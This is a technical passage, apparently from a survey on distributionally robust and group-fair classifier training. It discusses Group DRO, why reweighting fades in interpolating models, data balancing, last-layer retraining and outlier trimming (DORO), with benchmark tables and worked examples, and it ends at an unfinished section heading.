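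The table shows their results on Adult with a fraction of the gender labels flipped. Each cell gives the overall AUC and the largest difference between it and the AUC of any pairing.

| Method | 10% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AUC maximisation without fairness | 0.916 / 0.079 | 0.913 / 0.077 |
| InterFairAUC | 0.903 / 0.038 | 0.901 / 0.037 |
| MinimaxFairAUC | 0.906 / 0.035 | 0.901 / 0.038 |
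| Wu and colleagues | 0.906 / 0.033 | 0.898 / 0.032 |

The new method has the smallest gaps, though they are only slightly smaller than those of the other fairness methods. In the 50% column, half of the two-valued labels are flipped at random, which leaves no information about gender. All three fairness methods still halve the gap there, so much of their benefit must come from something other than the group labels. On deepfakes, the new method also had smaller gaps than the competing methods, but with one of the two networks its AUC was somewhat lower than the strongest competitor's on all four test sets.

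The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It requires that no pairing's AUC exceed the overall AUC. Because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the pairings' AUCs, they must all be equal. But with any positive radius, the adversary can raise a pairing's AUC by shifting weight to correctly ranked examples. Only a classifier that ranks every pair correctly, or none, meets the constraint exactly, so in practice the constraint acts as a penalty.

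### Making do with fewer group labels

Group DRO needs a group label on every training and validation example, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that these labels often have to be made by hand or with an automatic tool. Recent methods need far fewer group labels. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a small set with group labels to choose weights for a larger set without them. They train a network with ERM and freeze everything but its last layer. They then retrain that layer on weighted held-out examples, repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the worst group's loss on the labelled set.

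The adjustment uses the influence function, which estimates how a slight increase in example $i$'s weight changes the loss $R_g$ of group $g$ in the labelled set:

$$-\,\nabla R_g(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Intrinsic reweighting also compares gradients, but it leaves out $H$ and takes its target from the highest losses instead of labelled groups. The matrix accounts for the whole retrained solution and not just the next gradient step. Computing its inverse is affordable because only the last layer changes.

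In the toy problem at $\theta=-0.8$, $H=2$ and the minority's gradient is −3.6. The influence of a majority example is $3.6\times0.4/2=0.72$, so extra weight on it would raise the minority's loss. The influence of a minority example is −6.48, so extra weight on it would lower that loss. A mislabelled example gains weight only if fitting its label would help the target group, however high its own loss is.

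Qiao and colleagues report worst-group accuracy one point higher on average than the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses group labels only for validation. During training, it splits the examples into two groups according to how clearly the network's features place each one in its recorded class. It then refits the last layer on balanced validation data and chooses the network that does best after refitting. Among methods with the same access to group labels, it raised average worst-group accuracy over the paper's benchmarks from 83.9% to 87.0%. The paper's theory bounds the loss on the true groups only if each lies within a known total variation distance of one of the inferred groups, and checking this requires the missing group labels.

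## Why a trained classifier may ignore its weights

All the methods so far assume that different weights lead to a different classifier. This assumption can fail for two unrelated reasons. First, training may lower the worst-case loss without changing which predictions are wrong, even in small models. Second, a model that fits every training example almost perfectly has hardly any loss left to reweight.

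### When the adversary counts mistakes

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction (the 0-1 loss), and the classifier's error rate is $e$. The adversary can only move weight from correct predictions to mistakes. If the mistakes end up with a share $q$ of the total weight, each mistake has weight $q/e$ and each correct prediction has weight $(1-q)/(1-e)$. The χ² divergence is then

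$$e\Big(\frac qe-1\Big)^2+(1-e)\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-e}-1\Big)^2=\frac{(q-e)^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

The worst-case loss is $q$ itself. Setting the divergence equal to the radius $r$ gives

$$q=\min\Big\{1,\;e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}\Big\}.$$

At $r=1$, an error rate of $e=0.1$ gives a worst-case error of 0.4, and $e=0.2$ gives 0.6. The worst-case error rises with $e$ until it reaches 1 at $e=1/(1+r)$. Below that point, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error therefore also has the lowest ordinary error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for f-divergences in general.

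Consider a population with a 10% minority. Classifier A is wrong about every member of the minority and right about everyone else, so its error rate is 10%. Classifier B is wrong about 12% of each group. At $r=1$ the worst-case error is 0.40 for A and 0.44 for B, so A scores better on the criterion even though it fails the whole minority. Raising the radius to 9, the smallest radius that covers a 10% group, does not help, because both worst-case errors are then 1. The same problem affects model selection. A designer who chooses settings by worst-case error on validation data will choose those with the lowest ordinary error.

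Training uses smoother losses. Hu and colleagues extend the result to the logistic, hinge and exponential losses for two classes and to cross-entropy for several. They assume that the model class contains every possible function and that the trainer knows the true population, not just a sample. Under these assumptions, the classifier predicts the most likely class for each input, as ERM would, wherever the adversary leaves any weight.

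Reweighting can change a classifier's probabilities without changing its predictions. For example, the KL adversary with $\tau=1$ multiplies the slope of each example's log loss by a factor proportional to $\exp(\ell)$, which turns the log loss into the exponential loss. Suppose 70% of the people with certain features are positive. ERM gives them a probability of 0.70, and training against the adversary gives them about 0.60. Both classifiers predict "positive" for everyone with these features, so if the other 30% all belong to one minority group, both are wrong about all of them.

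The result is weaker for limited models and finite samples. If a model, even a deep network, outputs a single number, any stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more. Hu and colleagues conclude that worst-case training still aims at the classifier that is best for the training data. But a limited model cannot be right everywhere, and a steeper loss can change where it makes mistakes. That leaves room for gains such as those in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, which used a linear classifier. The argument also does not apply to ordinary regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

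### Tying the weights together

The proofs require an adversary that can weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues instead have the user sort the examples into categories and let the adversary change only the categories' shares, within an f-divergence ball. This is Group DRO with a limited radius. For a small χ² radius, the worst-case loss is again the average plus $\sqrt r$ times a standard deviation, but now the standard deviation is of the categories' error rates, weighted by their shares. The penalty therefore depends only on differences between categories. With the two groups as categories and $r=1$, classifier A still scores 0.40, but B scores 0.12 because its errors are spread evenly across the groups, so the criterion now prefers B.

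Their experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the class labels as categories and a KL radius of 0.5. On Adult, the worst-case error over the allowed class mixes was 30.4% for both ERM and the unrestricted adversary, and 19.1% for the restricted one. The restricted adversary's ordinary error was 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for ERM. The restricted adversary had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and practically tied with ERM on the other. The comparison favours the restricted adversary, since the test used the same categories and radius as its training. The unrestricted adversary had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets.

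### Models that fit every example

Restricting the adversary to groups does not help if the model can fit every training example. An interpolating classifier has near-zero loss on each one, so every weighted average of its losses is also near zero, and it is close to optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. Many parameter settings fit the data this well, and the weights can matter only if they influence which one training reaches.

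With squared loss and a linear model, they do not. Take two training examples with three features each: $x_1=(1,1,0)$ with target 3 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with target 0. Starting from $\theta=0$, every gradient step adds some multiple of $x_1$ and some multiple of $x_2$, so $\theta$ always has the form $a x_1+b x_2$. Fitting both targets requires

$$2a+b=3,\qquad a+2b=0,$$

which gives $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $\theta=(2,1,-1)$. The weights change the route to this point, but they do not appear in the equations. Other solutions exist, such as $(3,0,0)$, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them.

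Zhai and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, every weighting scheme whose training loss reaches zero ends at the same solution as ERM from the same starting point, even if the weights change during training. The loss reaches zero if each weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. In their example with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same values for all 784 parameters. Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training, and the gap between the reweighted network's predictions and ERM's approaches zero as the width grows.

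Classification works differently because the log loss never quite reaches zero. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the score in favour of its recorded label. For large margins the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. This matters when margins are around 5 but not when they are in the hundreds. Margins keep growing because larger ones always lower the loss.

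Suppose a classifier with score $\theta x+b$ is trained on two points, one at −1 with a negative label and one at +1 with a positive label. If the positive point has weight 100, the best $b$ is about 2.3, which puts the boundary at $-2.3/\theta$. At $\theta=5$ that is −0.46, and at $\theta=23$ it is −0.10. As $\theta$ grows, the boundary approaches 0, halfway between the points. This is the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of each class, and it does not depend on the weights. The boundary approaches it slowly because the gradient shrinks as $e^{-\theta}$, so $\theta$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the boundary's distance from 0 therefore roughly squares the number of steps required.

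Zhai and colleagues show that any weighting scheme leads a linear classifier to this boundary if the inputs are linearly independent, no weight shrinks to zero, the training error goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges. The condition on the weights matters because χ² and CVaR adversaries do give some examples zero weight. An example whose weight stays at zero is in effect removed from the data, which can move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, also explain formally why weights lose their effect, including in cases where training adjusts the weights along with the model.

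These results describe linear models and extremely wide networks trained for a very long time. The evidence for ordinary networks comes from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018), in which a convolutional network was trained to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data (epochs), there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed with each other on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

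Flipping 5% of the labels did not restore the weights' effect, because the network could still fit the flipped labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not restore it either. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of it. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, although Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. In a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, because training stops early.

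### Regularisation and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues test this on three datasets: Waterbirds; CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men; and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. With standard settings, the networks fit the training data almost perfectly. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, first for ERM and then for Group DRO. The last column gives results with each method tuned separately, and its middle figure is for fixed weights that balance the groups.

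| Data | Standard training | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping | Each method tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 63.7 / 88.0 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 47.8 / 83.3 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | not reported | 66.0 / 77.7 | 66.4 / 64.8 / 77.7 |

The strong L2 penalty is 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. It stops the network from fitting all the training data, so training has to trade off performance between groups, and the weights determine that tradeoff. On Waterbirds, training accuracy on the small group falls to 35.7% with ERM but stays at 97.5% with group DRO. This agrees with the theory of Zhai and colleagues, in which an L2 penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably.

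The two middle columns exaggerate the benefit, because the settings that help Group DRO harm ERM. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, Group DRO gains 11 to 41 points over ERM and 3 to 13 over fixed weights, but its average accuracy is 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. In the first column, Group DRO was already 17 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds with perfect training accuracy, so its weights had some effect, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

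Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group of size $n_g$ before the adversary compares them. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) and 0.03 to that of the largest (3,498 photographs). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$, error shifted from the smaller groups to the larger ones.

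### Scoring the adversary on held-out data

Once training losses are near zero, the adversary can't use them to tell which group needs more weight. Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024) address this with bi-level Group DRO in *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*. The classifier trains on one dataset, and the adversary raises the weight of groups with high error rates on another. Both datasets need group labels.

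The adversary then has an accurate signal, but the classifier may still not respond to its weights. A second change deals with this. For correctly classified examples, the new loss gradually replaces the margin $m$ with $m/q$, where $q$ is the adversary's weight for the group. An ordinary weight becomes negligible as margins grow, whereas dividing the margin has an effect that grows with it. On separable data a linear classifier then converges to a boundary with

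$$y_i\,\theta^{\top}\phi(x_i)\ge q_{g_i}\quad\text{for every example,}$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ are the example's features and $y_i=\pm1$ its label. For the points at −1 and +1, with $q=0.2$ and $q=0.8$, the boundary settles at −0.6. It is four times as far from the heavily weighted point as from the other, however long training lasts.

Every method used a weak L2 penalty in training, so the networks could fit the data closely. The table gives worst-group test error in per cent. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and HAM10K contains images of skin lesions.

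| Data | ERM | Group DRO | Bi-level | Bi-level with divided margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8 | 33.2 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| Adult | 44.1 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| HAM10K | 16.1 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| German credit | 100.0 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 63.8 |

Most of the improvement over Group DRO comes from the held-out data. The new loss clearly helps only on Waterbirds. The German credit results vary by more than 20 points between splits, so they are weak evidence. On Waterbirds, the bi-level method's error of 10.1% is about the same as the 8.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with a carefully tuned penalty, but it has the advantage of not needing strong regularisation.

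The generalisation guarantee depends on the size of the smallest held-out group, not on the size of the network. With four groups, 100 possible weightings, 56 held-out examples in the smallest group and 95% confidence, the bound allows the true worst-group error to exceed the measured error by 28 percentage points.

### Discarding examples and retraining the last layer

Weights need regularisation to have a lasting effect, but removing examples changes the data. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of a class changed their networks' predictions even though reweighting did not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding examples until all groups are equal in size can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the features have heavy tails. This is because the classifier's boundary depends on extreme points, and a larger group tends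 to have more of them.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared such balancing with Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and dataset, with five runs each, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Every method in the table therefore needs group labels for validation. Just Train Twice briefly trains an ERM model, then trains another on data that repeat the examples the first one misclassified. The last two columns show how accuracy changes without group labels in validation and with only weak regularisation.

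| Method | Group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy (%) | No group labels in validation | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1 | −19.7 | −9.9 |
| Weights that balance classes | no | 76.2 | −13.1 | −6.5 |
| Discarding to balance classes | no | 69.6 | −24.4 | −8.5 |
| Weights that balance groups | yes | 78.4 | −17.2 | −12.0 |
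| Discarding to balance groups | yes | 78.8 | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | −14.9 | −10.3 |

Most methods lose more than the 7 points that separate ERM from Group DRO when group labels are removed from validation. Much of Group DRO's apparent gain over ERM also depends on how well researchers tune ERM. Here ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, versus 63.7% and 47.8% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues.

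Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and the next best method reached 69.6%. On the other three datasets, discarding examples averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. The misleading cue in MultiNLI is a handful of negation words, which appear in only a small share of the sentences. Balancing the six groups removes this cue but keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 examples, which hurts performance. Balancing shrinks Waterbirds about as drastically, from 4,795 photographs to 224, without the same harm, probably because the networks had already learned useful image features from ImageNet.

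Discarding examples also makes training faster, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO. Balanced weights with early stopping can also leave majority examples unused. On CelebA, the best such run stopped after about three balanced epochs, having seen only 44% of the majority examples.

Last-layer retraining trains most of the network on all the data and balances the groups only in the final step. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained with ERM learn features of the object as well as the background. The method therefore retrains only the last layer, as Qiao and colleagues do, but on a small set with equal groups, which is the only data that needs group labels. Some useful features may be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious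 Correlations*, retrain on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Recent comparisons

Balancing again did better in newer tests on text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods for training classifiers on documents from two sources, such as two hospitals. In training, positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the researchers reversed this pattern at test time. The three datasets covered drug abuse in clinical notes, deaths in hospital and hate speech. Average worst-group accuracy was 57% for both ERM and Group DRO, 60% for last-layer retraining, 64% for repeating examples from small groups and 65% for discarding examples from large ones. The researchers had source labels for both training and validation.

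Repeating examples worked almost as well as discarding them, so this test gives little support to the idea that the effect of extra weight always fades. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which is a form of early stopping. On the hospital data, even the best methods classified only 47% of the worst group correctly.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* reports that training with the χ² adversary and no group labels gave an average accuracy of 79.8% on CivilComments, but only 24.7% on the worst of the 16 groups defined by combinations of identity and label.

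The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests image classifiers under harder conditions, with little data and a misleading cue that is almost as strong in the validation set as in training. It compares Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of training images to break the link between the cue and the label, was the most consistent and the only one of the five that needed no group labels.

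The researchers ran the other four methods with true group labels and again with labels from an automatic tool, which performed poorly when the minority groups were tiny. Small groups also make validation unreliable. If only five validation images come from the smallest group, each one changes that group's accuracy by 20 points, so choosing a penalty strength or a stopping time is largely guesswork. The researchers applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the misleading cue. Group DRO is normally used from the start of training, so their results may underrate it.

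Counterfactual images avoid the problem of fading weights because they are new data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) similarly lets the adversary shift the examples within each group by a limited Wasserstein distance, as well as reweight the groups. The paper reports strong results when the minority group itself changes between training and testing, where it finds that existing robust methods consistently fail. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns the settings of such an ambiguity set by bi-level optimisation. Both methods still define their sets using known groups.

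## Why worst-case weights favour wrong labels, and trimming as a remedy

In the earlier ten-example dataset, the eight majority examples each had a loss of 0.2 and the two minority examples each had a loss of 1.0. The χ² adversary at radius $r=1$ gave each minority example a weight of 3. Now suppose an annotator mislabels one majority example. The classifier still predicts its true class and gives the recorded label a probability of 5%, so the example's loss is 3.0.

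The average loss is now 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.85. The mislabelled example gets a weight of 3.78, which is 38% of the total. The weight of each minority example falls from 3 to 1.42, reducing the minority's share from 60% to 28%.

Further training makes this worse. Suppose the loss on the minority examples falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The mislabelled example keeps its loss of 3.0, because the classifier still predicts its true class. The adversary then gives the minority examples a weight of 0.95 each, less than under ERM, and the mislabelled one 3.97. A hard but correctly labelled example loses weight as the classifier learns it, while a mislabelled one keeps its weight until the classifier either memorises the wrong label or gets worse on similar examples.

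### Dropping the highest losses

An obvious remedy is trimming, which drops the few highest losses and then computes worst-case weights on the rest. The table shows trimming applied to the ten examples at $r=1$. The weights average 1 over the examples that remain.

| Labels | Examples dropped | Weight at 0.2 | Weight at 1.0 (minority) | Weight at 3.0 (wrong label) | Minority's share of the weight |
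|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 0 | 0.48 | 1.42 | 3.78 | 28% |
| One wrong | 1 | 0.47 | 2.87 | dropped | 64% |
| One wrong | 2 | 0.62 | 3.65 for one, other dropped | dropped | 46% |
| One wrong | 3 | 1 | both dropped | dropped | 0% |
| All correct | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | none | 60% |
| All correct | 1 | 0.65 | 3.83 for one, other dropped | none | 43% |
| All correct | 2 | 1 | both dropped | none | 0% |

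Dropping one example works very well when exactly one label is wrong. Dropping two more examples removes the minority from training, which is worse for the minority than ERM. Trimming uses only the size of the loss, so it can't separate rare-group examples from mislabelled ones when their losses match.

### Outliers in COMPAS

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether one method could protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues studied this question after finding that worst-case training did badly on real data. On the COMPAS criminal records, with 5,049 training examples, CVaR and the χ² method had lower test accuracy than ERM, both on average and for the worst group. The two methods' accuracy also fluctuated between epochs while their training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was not the cause.

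The researchers then removed suspected outliers by training a model with ERM, deleting the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeating this with a fresh model until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining 4,049 examples, worst-case training became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, ERM hardly changed, but both worst-case methods became much worse and unstable again.

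The flipping test is the stronger evidence, because those labels are known to be wrong. The deleted examples were the ones that ERM fitted worst, and some may have been correctly labelled people who were hard to predict. Flipping does damage because CVaR can give the flipped examples a large share of the weight. If they are all among the highest losses, they get 40% of the total weight with $\alpha=0.5$ and all of it with $\alpha=0.2$.

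### How DORO works

Zhai and colleagues call their remedy DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It starts from a standard model of contaminated data, due to the statistician Peter Huber:

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)\,P+\epsilon\,\tilde P .$$

Here $P$ is the clean population, $\tilde P$ is an arbitrary distribution of outliers, and $\epsilon$, which is below one half, is the fraction of outliers. The trainer sees only $P_{\text{train}}$ but wants a low worst-group loss on $P$. DORO minimises

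$$\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P')\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)],\qquad\text{where } P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\text{ for some }\tilde P'.$$

The inner maximum is over the adversary's weights, as usual. The outer minimum is over which fraction $\epsilon$ of the data to discard before the adversary sets the weights. Discarding the examples with the highest losses always minimises the worst-case loss.

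Each training step works on a batch of $n$ examples:

1. Compute the loss on every example and sort the losses from highest to lowest.
2. Drop the $\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ highest.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that minimises the dual problem on the examples that remain.
4. Take one gradient step on $\theta$ to lower the resulting worst-case loss.

With the settings that worked best for CVaR on CelebA, a batch has 400 photographs and $\epsilon=0.005$, so each step drops two. On COMPAS the batch size is 128 and $\epsilon=0.2$, so each step drops 25 examples. The best $\alpha$ on COMPAS was 0.5, so the model trains on the half of the remaining 103 examples with the highest loss.

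DORO chooses which examples to drop afresh at every step, so an example dropped early can count later. Deleting outliers in advance, as in the COMPAS test, requires retraining the model several times and does not work for streaming data. DORO avoids both problems, but its objective is generally not convex, unlike that of the ordinary minimax problem, because it takes the minimum of several convex functions. Gradient descent can therefore settle on the wrong set of examples to drop, even with a linear classifier.

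### What trimming can guarantee

Zhai and colleagues first bound how far the minimiser of the trimmed objective can be from the best model on clean data. Assume that the loss of the trained model has a finite moment of order $2k$, and let $\sigma=(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^{2k}])^{1/2k}$. The excess worst-case loss on $P$ is then at most a constant times

$$\sigma\,\epsilon^{\,1-\frac1{2k}}\;\text{ for CVaR},\qquad \sigma\,\epsilon^{\,\frac12-\frac1{2k}}\;\text{ for }\chi^2\text{ with }k>1 .$$

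With $k=2$, cutting the contamination by a factor of 16 divides the CVaR bound by 8 but the χ² bound only by 2. CVaR is less fragile because it caps every weight.

No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. The proof uses just two candidate models. The following numbers illustrate it for CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training data and 0 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. There are two possible explanations:

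- The 1% is a real part of the population. Model A's CVaR is then $0.01\times10/0.1=1.0$, and model B is better by 0.5.
- The 1% consists of outliers. Model A's loss on the clean population is then 0, and it is better by 0.5.

The training data are identical in both cases, so any rule for choosing between A and B is wrong by 0.5 in one of them. Neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. Choosing correctly in both cases requires information from outside the training set, such as a clean validation set or an assumption about how errors arise. The proof therefore shows that the ambiguity in the table above limits every method, not just trimming.

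A further theorem bounds the loss $R_k$ of every group with at least a share $\alpha$ of the clean population:

$$R_k\;\le\;\max\Big\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon},\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the trimmed CVaR loss on the training data and $\sigma^2$ now bounds the average squared loss. This is weaker than it looks. With no robust training at all, such a group's average loss cannot exceed $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The theorem improves on that only if $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ is below $\alpha/9$. For a group with 20% of the population, contamination must be below about 2%. For the smallest group in CelebA, it must be below 0.1%, a fifth of the $\epsilon$ that worked best there.

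### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. For CelebA and CivilComments, they defined 16 overlapping groups by combining each of eight attributes, such as sex and religion, with each of the two classes. The table lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
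| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ² | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ² with trimming | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

Trimming helped most clearly with CVaR on CelebA, where it recovered ten of the twelve points of average accuracy that CVaR had lost and raised worst-group accuracy by almost six. The researchers report that trimming improved both measures on every dataset, but for the χ² method on CelebA the average fell by 1.7 points, and the worst group's gain was well within the margin of error. On COMPAS, the best trimmed method beat ERM by 0.4 points for the worst group, a difference of at most nine people, since the whole test set has about 2,160.

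Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ². Worst-group accuracy still varied by 16.8 points for CVaR and 13.0 for χ², compared with 8.6 for ERM, so the choice of epoch matters a great deal.

The researchers used group labels on the validation set to select epochs and to choose $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. On CelebA, they also tried selecting epochs without these labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with $\alpha=0.2$ and, for the trimmed methods, $\epsilon=0.005$.

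| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR with trimming | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| χ² | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| χ² with trimming | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Without group labels, ERM had the best worst-group accuracy under every selection rule. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that worst-case methods need better selection rules, and leave the question open. They also note that, by Hu and colleagues' theorem, no rule can provably beat selecting by average accuracy without assumptions about the groups.

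The chosen settings also leave the smallest groups outside the method's guarantee. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, are 0.85% of the training photographs, but the trimmed methods did best with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.25. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ bounds the loss only of groups with at least 20% of the data. Matching $\alpha$ to the smallest group would mean training on three photographs from each batch of 400, so the larger value is understandable, but the gains for small groups are then an empirical result that the theory does not guarantee.

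The amount of trimming is similarly hard to interpret. With $\alpha=0.2$, worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at $\epsilon=0.005$ and then fell, and the researchers conjecture that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong. Another explanation for the fall is that once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.0085, trimming can discard as many photographs as the smallest group contains.

Zhai and colleagues describe DORO as a positive answer to the question Hashimoto and colleagues left open. The CelebA and CivilComments results support the narrower claim that trimming repairs much of the damage outliers do to CVaR if group labels are available for tuning.

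### Guarantees under deliberate contamination

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's bounds apply to the exact minimiser of the trimmed objective, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to come near it. They also think f-divergence sets are a poor starting point because such sets amplify extreme examples.

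Li and her co-authors separate contamination, which happens before training, from the shift between training and test populations, which happens after it. Earlier work had often merged the two problems, and some researchers had tried to cover both with one larger uncertainty set. Li and her co-authors prove that, as the allowed shift goes to zero, a leading version of this approach becomes a variant of CVaR that discards the lowest losses and keeps the outliers, which is the reverse of trimming.

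In their own setting, an enemy inspects the clean sample and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with anything at all. The uncertainty set uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, and the model is linear, with a convex loss that changes at a rate of at most $\zeta$. For such models the worst case has a simple form:

$$\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w)]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w)]+\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\| .$$

No example weights remain that could concentrate on an outlier. The features enter the model update only through weighted sums of the feature vectors, which a robust mean estimator can compute with bounded error despite the replaced points. The final error is at most a constant times $\|w^*\|\,\sigma\zeta\sqrt\epsilon$, where $w^*$ is the best solution and $\sigma$ measures the spread of the features. Cutting the contamination $\epsilon$ to a quarter halves this bound. The number of features affects how much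 data the method needs, but not the error bound.

This guarantee comes with an efficient algorithm, but it applies to a different problem from the one Hashimoto and colleagues posed. The objective is the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so a neglected minority influences the fit only in proportion to its size, as under ERM.

The work of Cao and colleagues on learning a neuron is closer to the group problem, since their adversary reweights known groups whose labels may contain arbitrary errors. Their guarantee holds only up to a constant factor. This is unavoidable because no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best neuron under arbitrary label noise, even with a single group and normally distributed inputs.

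In exchange, the method needs only about $d\log K/\epsilon^2$ examples from each of $K$ groups, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is now the extra error allowed. An earlier result for a single neuron, where a χ² adversary reweights individual examples, needed a strong penalty on the adversary and a bound on the fourth moment of the loss. Cao and colleagues need neither, but they require the inputs in every group to be well spread in all directions, which real data may not satisfy.

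### Looking at features instead of losses

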